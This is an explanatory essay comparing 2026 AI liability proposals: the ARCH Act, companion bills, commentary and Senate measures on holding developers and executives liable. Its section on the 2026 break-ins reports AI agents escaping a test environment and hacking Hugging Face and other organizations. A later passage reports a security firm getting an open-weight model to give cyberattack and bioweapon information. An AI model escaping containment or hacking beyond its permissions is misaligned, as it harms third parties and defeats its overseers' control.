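On July 24, 2026, FLI published the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (ARCH Act), a model bill by Tsalidis that any state legislature could adopt. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (Tsalidis, 2026), published with it, makes a short case for the bill. Like Appendix C, the ARCH Act declares a kind of AI development abnormally dangerous by statute.

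The bill also starts from Aguirre's premise that nobody can hold an AI system responsible. An AI model would not be a legal person, and a developer could not defend itself by showing that its model had acted autonomously or contrary to its design. The bill's findings trace every catastrophic harm to decisions by "the persons who designed, trained, and released" the model. From there, the bill differs from the proposal in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*.

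| | Appendix C (March 2025) | ARCH Act (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Highly general, capable and autonomous AI | AI that can work in at least two cognitive domains and could cause catastrophic harm, from a developer that has used more than 10²⁶ FLOP in a training run |
| Harms covered | Any harm | 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or illnesses, more than $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure |
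| Safe harbors | Five: low compute, weak, narrow, passive, guaranteed safe | None, though single-task models and smaller developers fall outside the bill |
| Executives | Personally liable for gross negligence or willful misconduct | No separate rule; a hands-on chief executive might count as a "developer" |
| Board members | Same rule as executives | Exempt unless they have day-to-day managerial authority |
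| Criminal penalties | For the most egregious cases | None |

The bill has no test of autonomy, so it could cover a chat model that only answers questions if its answers were good enough to help someone make a biological weapon, which is the example in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026). Aguirre's safe harbor for passive systems might have protected the developer of such a model. The bill is broader than the essay in this respect, but it covers a much narrower range of harm.

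Deaths and injuries can meet the thresholds for harm by adding up over twelve months, across all of one developer's models, without a single disaster. If a company's medical chatbots caused 100 separate deaths in a year, the families could sue without proving negligence or a defect. After 99 deaths they would have to rely on ordinary law, a cutoff that Appendix C does not have.

The bill's compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP is the highest level at which Aguirre would have set his low-compute harbor, although the figure is in brackets so that each state can adjust it. FLI's summary applies the threshold to models trained with more than that amount, but the text of the bill applies it to developers. A company that has carried out one training run of that size would also be liable for its smaller models if they were capable of catastrophic harm.

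#### Who pays along the chain of development

Frontier developers in the "chain of development" are jointly and severally liable, meaning those whose work on the model, or on an earlier model it was built on, contributed to the harm. Hosts, deployers, universities and end users are exempt if they are independent of those developers. Fine-tuners that have never carried out a training run above the threshold are also exempt.

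Suppose the loss in the invented $3 billion accident is all property damage, and only the base-model developer meets the compute test. Under the ARCH Act, victims could claim only from the developer, and the bill would give the developer no right to recover anything from the host. The developer would bear the full $3 billion, compared with $2.4 billion or less in the earlier calculation. If the developer were insolvent, the victims would have to sue the host under ordinary law.

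FLI's reason for protecting the smaller companies is that frontier developers use contracts to pass liability on to businesses that have little ability to test or fix the models. The bill would void such contracts. But protecting the smaller companies would also deprive victims of a second solvent defendant, and providing one is much of the purpose of joint and several liability. That rule would matter mainly when one frontier developer had built on another's model.

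A developer could also have to pay for harm caused by a model it never released, because the chain includes the developer of any base model from which another company distilled the harmful one. The chain excludes contributions too remote for a reasonable jury to call a proximate cause, and developers would invoke that exclusion if someone had copied their model without permission.

A special rule applies to developers that publish a model's weights, the numerical values that allow anyone to run and modify it. For five years after release, they would be strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any deployment of the model or any model derived from it. This partly answers Ramakrishnan's worry that publishing a model may carry less legal risk than keeping it on the company's servers. Victims would still have to prove which model caused the harm. The bill also doesn't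 make clear whether the general rule of strict liability would continue after the five years.

#### Penalties and the missing safe harbors

Victims could sue individually or as a class within six years of discovering the injury. A state attorney general could seek an injunction and civil penalties of up to $5 million per violation, with no cap where the harm involved critical infrastructure. For a company worth $1 trillion, $5 million is the sort of fine Aguirre calls inconsequential. Damages are the greater threat, but they are limited by what the company owns.

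The ARCH Act therefore leaves open the gap that best justifies personal liability. It does not require insurance, provide for punitive damages of the kind Weil proposes, or expressly penalize the people who make the decision, so the trillion-dollar company in the earlier example would still go ahead with its project.

The ARCH Act also does not preserve the incentive that Aguirre built into his safe harbors. Evidence of safety would not help a developer in court, so gathering it would benefit the developer only by making an accident less likely. A company worried that future plaintiffs could use its documents would have less reason to investigate safety than under Aguirre's plan.

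It is also unclear how early an attorney general could step in. Aguirre wanted legislation to describe the situations in which a judge could halt development before any harm occurred. The ARCH Act authorizes injunctions but does not list such situations, and it creates liability only after a catastrophe.

### Could the bill reach a chief executive?

The ARCH Act's definition of "frontier AI developer" covers both the company that trains the model and any "person" that controls the company by exercising "day-to-day managerial authority" over how AI models are built, tested or released. On one reading, this includes a chief executive who runs the training program and decides when to release a model, although the Act never mentions executives.

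The exemption for board members supports that reading, because it would serve little purpose if the definition could never include individuals. Under the exemption, an individual member of a governing body is not a developer if he or she "does not exercise such managerial authority". A chief executive who sits on the board and directs the work every day would not qualify for it.

If a court agreed, she would be worse off than under Appendix C. The bill imposes liability "without regard to fault", so she could owe the whole $3 billion after an accident that no reasonable precaution would have prevented.

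There are good reasons to doubt that a court would go so far. The bill does not define "person". Its language about control resembles the usual wording for corporate groups, and a later section refers to a "parent, subsidiary, or affiliate" in similar terms. In its own summary, FLI says that liability falls on a small number of companies. A judge might reasonably expect a legislature that wanted to expose individuals to bankruptcy without proof of fault to say so plainly. Adding one sentence to the bill could settle the question either way.

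The bill's ban on shifting liability by contract could also, if read literally, void a frontier developer's liability insurance. The ban voids any provision that requires someone other than a frontier developer to indemnify a frontier developer for liability under the bill, and an insurance policy is a promise to indemnify. The chief executive's insurance could be void too if she counted as a developer, though the company could still promise to cover her because it is a frontier developer. FLI presents the ban as protection for smaller businesses against predatory contracts, and probably did not mean it to void insurance.

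### The product liability bill and the AI Threat Prevention Act

FLI's companion bill, Tsalidis's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, covers harm on any scale. It would classify frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. Victims would have to show that a model was defective, which the ARCH Act does not require, but they could also hold deployers and distributors jointly and severally liable if each had contributed to the harm. In the $3 billion case, the fine-tuner and the host would again be possible defendants.

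Under the companion bill, courts deciding whether a model is defective would consider whether people could realistically understand and override it, whether the developer's safety and security procedures were adequate, and how rigorous and independent the developer's testing was before release. Developers would have to keep test results, incident reports and records of shutdown authority for at least six years. If the records were missing, the court could infer that they would have counted against the developer.

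Although that last provision is aimed at companies, it would help with the problem of proof, because a case against an executive would also need records of who could have shut a system down. Because poor testing would count against a developer, the bill also gives developers some incentive to investigate risks, which the ARCH Act does not.

It contains no criminal penalties and no rule specifically for executives. But it uses the same language about managerial authority as the ARCH Act and defines "person" to include individuals, which makes it easier to argue that a hands-on chief executive could be liable under it. The victim would still have to prove a defect.

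On December 4, 2026, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) released Hamza Chaudhry's proposal for a federal *AI Threat Prevention Act*. The act would require independent safety testing before AI systems are used or deployed and would ban the most dangerous ones. This is closer to Aguirre's licensing tiers than to his liability rules, and it fits his view that AI governance should eventually rely mostly on regulation. FLI's summary does not mention penalties, so it leaves unclear whether executives who broke the rules would face any.

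## How have commentators and lawmakers responded?

Aguirre's proposal to hold AI executives personally liable seems to have drawn very little comment, because discussion of his essay has centered on the call to stop AGI. The same idea became a political issue in the autumn of 2026, after AI agents broke into several organizations' computers. Investors, journalists and lawmakers then took it up, but there is no evidence that they got it from Aguirre or FLI.

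### Reactions to Aguirre and FLI

The Future of Life Institute's own podcast interview with Aguirre about the essay lasted more than 70 minutes. Liability is not among its twelve listed topics, while about 17 minutes went to monitoring training runs and whether reasoning models undermine limits on computing power. That is unsurprising, since the essay mentions personal liability only in one clause of an appendix, a phrase in the main text and a footnote.

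The idea reached newspapers through the Pro-Human AI Declaration. In March 2026 Dawn, a Pakistani daily, highlighted criminal liability for executives as one of the Declaration's specific demands. It said the demand covered executives whose products cause "serious harm", which is broader than the Declaration's own wording on catastrophes and prohibited child-targeted systems. The critics Dawn mentions, in Silicon Valley and the White House, object to FLI's work as a whole, calling it "AI doomerism" that will slow innovation and help China in the AI race.

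Aguirre has a better answer than the Declaration's supporters to the criticism that personal liability would slow innovation. His clause spares careful executives, so their companies could innovate quickly without exposing them to liability. Under the Declaration's looser wording, an executive who feared prosecution after any catastrophe might well slow down. But Aguirre also wants companies to hold back from AGI, so he intends some of the slowdown that critics object to.

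FLI published the ARCH Act only in July, and specific responses to it are hard to find as well.

### The break-ins of 2026

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents carried out the attack, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Anthropic, Meta and Google later disclosed that their models had also hacked other organizations (ABC News, *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, 2026).

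A person who did the same would probably face charges. Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that the reports on the attack would read like an indictment with a confession if "OpenAI employee" replaced "AI agent". But nobody at OpenAI told the agents to break in. Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, prosecutors must show that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Leonard Bailey, a former head of a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, who would not look to the current law for a charge. FBI director Kash Patel has suggested focusing on people who create models in order to commit crimes.

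Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, told Johnson that this defense weakens with each incident. The first company whose agents hacked someone could say it had not known they would, but Kajunju argues that after the third or fourth case, another one is at least "knowing".

That argument fits Aguirre's threshold better than it fits the hacking law. An executive can know that agents sometimes break out without knowing that a particular agent is inside a particular computer, and gross negligence doesn't require her to know the latter. If she let agents with strong hacking skills run in a test environment after July 2026 without having anyone check that it was sealed, she could hardly call a break-in unforeseeable. Aguirre's clause could therefore apply to conduct that federal hacking law probably doesn't cover, as long as the agents were general, capable and autonomous enough.

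### The case for punishing individuals

Giorgos Tsetis comes closest to Aguirre's position. He co-founded the hair-supplement company Nutrafol and now invests in AI companies including Anthropic and xAI. Tsetis (2026), in *no one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, argues that corporate penalties are "just another line item", while AI leaders can make billions and risk nothing personally. He would punish leaders who release systems they know pose serious risks, who underfund their safety teams or ignore their warnings, or who hide problems from regulators and the public. He would not punish them for every failure, and he leaves open whether the penalties should be civil or criminal.

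Tsetis bases his main argument on his experience running Nutrafol. He writes that he knew what to test from a safety checklist, but that personal exposure made him worry about what the list omitted and insist on hearing bad news early. If AI executives reacted the same way, Ramakrishnan's fear that liability discourages companies from investigating their own products would be much less justified.

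One founder's account of his own company is weak evidence, though, and supplement makers work under a different rule from the one Tsetis proposes for AI. US food law covers supplements, so under *Park* an executive can be guilty of a violation she knew nothing about, which gives her a reason to look for violations. Tsetis's rule depends more on what leaders know, so it restores the incentive not to find out. His proposal to penalize leaders who underfund their safety teams would help, because a prosecutor could prove underfunding from budgets.

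The economist Dean Baker wants prosecutors to use existing laws. In *If the AI executives are driving drunk* (2026), an opinion piece republished by Resilience, he says sensible regulation would be desirable but doubts that the Trump administration's appointees would provide it. State prosecutors can act without those appointees' permission. Baker sets human extinction aside and imagines smaller disasters: an AI system hacks a city's traffic control and causes fatal crashes, falsifies clinical trial data so that a dangerous drug wins approval, or scrambles a bank's records beyond repair. Each is very unlikely, but he thinks so many disasters of this size are possible that one will probably happen fairly soon.

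His comparison with drunk driving suggests a way around the problem of intent. Prosecutors don't have to show that a drunk driver meant to hit anyone, and state manslaughter laws commonly cover reckless killing. A state could therefore charge an executive over the traffic deaths without proving that she wanted an AI system to hack anything. Charging her over the ruined bank would be harder, since no one died.

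Unlike drivers, who know the legal limit for alcohol and can stay under it, AI executives have no equivalent limit, so a jury would have to decide after the event how much testing was too little. Detailed safety standards, which Aguirre wants alongside liability, would give prosecutors a firmer basis for a case.

In *The Hammurabi solution to AI*, Carroll (2026) goes further than either of them by recommending strict liability for individuals as well as companies. The title refers to the Babylonian king whose laws required a builder to be put to death if a house he built collapsed and killed its owner. Under strict liability, prosecutors would not have to prove fault. It would also punish a chief executive who had done everything right, which Aguirre's threshold avoids.

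### Objections to strict liability

In *Strict liability is gaining traction*, *Fortune*'s AI editor Jeremy Kahn (2026) sees support growing for strict liability after the break-ins. He also warns that strict liability might not work, could curtail open-source AI, and might push AI companies into their customers' lines of business. All three warnings concern company liability, the larger part of Aguirre's plan.

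Doubts that strict liability would work are well founded for disasters large enough to bankrupt the company, but they are a weak reason to reject it for the many accidents a large developer could afford to pay for.

Strict liability is a harder choice for open models because a company that publishes a model's weights cannot watch how people use it or take it back. The company would be liable for uses it cannot stop, so some companies might stop publishing weights. The Taiwanese journalist 葉 (2026) reports in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models, which they say strengthen defenses and make AI more transparent.

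Supporters of strict liability can reply that the lack of control is what makes these releases dangerous. The British security company Mindgard got Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to produce dangerous information about cyberattacks and biological weapons. If nobody pays for such harm, the public bears the cost. Aguirre's safe harbors would also protect small, weak and narrow open models. His reply is less convincing for foreign models, because a US court may be unable to collect damages from a developer in Beijing. The rule could then discourage American companies from publishing models while people in the United States kept downloading Chinese ones.

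Kahn's warning about customers could plausibly come true. If a developer sold a model to a hospital chain and were strictly liable for whatever went wrong there, it would carry the risk while the hospital chain made most of the decisions and kept most of the profit. The developer might prefer to run its own medical service, where it could control how doctors use the model.

It could also charge the hospital more, or require it to share the cost of an accident. Appendix C would allow such contracts, but the ARCH Act would void many of them, so Kahn's point is a stronger objection to FLI's bill than to Aguirre's essay.

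### What lawmakers have proposed

| Measure | Whom it targets | Would it reach executives personally? | State of mind | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House policy | Anyone liable under existing law | Only where existing law does | Varies; knowledge or intent for hacking | In effect |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Operators and developers of agents that hack | Intended to, according to a sponsor | Operators: knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage. Developers: knew or had reason to know what it could do | Announced by October 1, 2026 |
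| CLAIM Act | Developers | No known rule on executives | None; reasonable care is no defense | Draft, October 2026 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Any person or entity that breaks the ban | Yes, with up to 20 years in prison | Not specified | Proposal |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Protects frontier developers | No new personal liability | Protection lost for intentional or reckless conduct | Bill, April 2026 |

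None of the three federal bills appears to have become law by early December 2026.

#### The White House

The Trump administration wants lawsuits to take the place of regulation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). He also opposes exempting AI companies from liability. President Trump has said the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). On October 9 his AI task force told companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair the damage, but it did not specify what would happen if they refused.

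Aguirre also thinks liability can start before regulation is ready, but he wants legislators to write new rules for it. Without them, it is unclear how careful a developer has to be, or whether the developer or the customer pays when an agent causes harm. Stanciuc reports that Weil fears an agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that nobody would be liable under today's law.

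Ohm offers the best defense of relying on existing law. Judges have adapted the common law to new technologies for centuries, and he told the Senate hearing that they could do so again in civil cases. This defense doesn't extend to criminal penalties, because federal courts cannot create new crimes. If the hacking law doesn't cover an executive whose agents broke into Hugging Face, only Congress can change it.

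#### The Senate push and the CLAIM Act

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, chaired the hearing on September 30, 2026. He said that if a recklessly made AI product crashes a hospital's emergency room or shuts down a bank, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible". According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), his planned bill would make companies liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment.

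Hawley's AI Agent Accountability Act, co-sponsored by Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, would amend the federal hacking law. Mills (2026) gives a more detailed account of the bill's tests in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*. A developer would be liable for failing to install reasonable safeguards if it knew, or had reason to know, what its system could do. This standard sounds lower than recklessness and is close to ordinary negligence. The bill attaches criminal as well as civil penalties to this standard, so its threshold for prosecution is far lower than Aguirre's.

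葉 reports that Murphy said executives should be punished too and might even go to jail. But the tests apply to "operators" and "developers", so executives' liability depends on whether those words cover the people who run a company. If they do, a chief executive could face prosecution for a mistake that Aguirre would leave to the company's insurers. Otherwise, prosecutors would have to show that she took part in the company's offense. The bill would let both state attorneys general and the Justice Department bring cases, so Patel's priorities at the FBI would matter less.

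Graham (2026) reported on October 1, in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, that the senators had introduced the bill, but LaCasse wrote a day later, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, that they had announced plans to introduce it.

Most of Hawley's fellow Republicans at the hearing were more worried about competition with China. Joni Ernst of Iowa said the United States must keep innovating and not fall behind. The bill would not limit how capable a model can be, and a country gains little from agents that break into its own government's websites, though a developer can reply that sealing test environments takes time that Chinese rivals may not spend. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI partly in protest in 2024, suggested to the senators that slowing AI self-improvement in the United States would slow China's progress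 too.

Ohm asked Congress to make developers and deployers strictly liable when an AI-related cyber incident kills or seriously injures someone, which is closer to Aguirre's rule for companies. He would also let victims sue under the hacking law.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has drafted a CLAIM Act that would make developers liable for harm even if they took reasonable care. The bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). A company in Hugging Face's position, which had not hired the agents that attacked it, would clearly benefit. Neither Ohm's recommendation nor what is known of Trahan's draft includes a rule for executives.

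#### The superintelligence ban

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would punish people for building dangerous AI, whether or not it harmed anyone. Persons who attempt to violate or circumvent the ban would face up to 20 years in prison. "Persons" is broad enough to include engineers as well as executives and board members. The sponsors' summary doesn't specify a state of mind, though criminal law normally requires intent for an attempt. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which presumably means forced dissolution.

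A ban of this kind could deter more reliably than punishment after a disaster. In the earlier example, the chief executive expected to gain $10 million and considered prison as bad as losing $1 billion, so a 1 percent chance of prison would be enough to stop her. Under Aguirre's clause, reaching that 1 percent required a 2 percent chance of disaster and a 50 percent chance of conviction afterward. Under the ban, prosecutors would only have to prove that the company was building the system, and a training run that fills a data center is hard to hide.

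The founder with a 1 percent stake would also reconsider. If he would lose his freedom and his $10 billion of shares upon conviction, a roughly 3 percent chance of being convicted would outweigh the $300 million he expected to gain.

The bill's weakness is its definition of "superintelligence", which includes any system that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. This is closer to what Aguirre calls AGI, but it omits his test of autonomy. An executive might not know whether the AI agent her company already sells is legal, and courts can strike down criminal laws that are too vague to follow. The sponsors would create a federal agency to write clear rules, and would pause advanced development until it had done so.

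#### Illinois SB 3444

OpenAI has backed an Illinois bill that would move the law in the opposite direction. According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026), SB 3444 would protect frontier developers from liability for "critical harms", which include the death or serious injury of at least 100 people and property damage of at least $1 billion. Developers would be protected only if they had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. The bill applies to models trained with more than $100 million worth of computing.

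SB 3444 and the ARCH Act cover many of the same disasters but treat them in opposite ways. Suppose the $3 billion accident was all property damage and the base-model developer had been careless but not reckless. The developer would owe the full $3 billion under the ARCH Act, but nothing under SB 3444 if it had published its reports. SB 3444 would give the whole company roughly the protection that Aguirre would give only to its executives.

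OpenAI says the bill focuses on the most serious risks while letting people and businesses keep using the technology. The company also warns against a "patchwork" of state rules, and the bill would lapse if Congress passed an overlapping law. These are reasonable arguments for uniform safety standards, but they don't justify making a careless developer's victims bear the loss. The reporting condition could usefully encourage disclosure. By October 2026, Illinois had enacted a frontier AI law covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).
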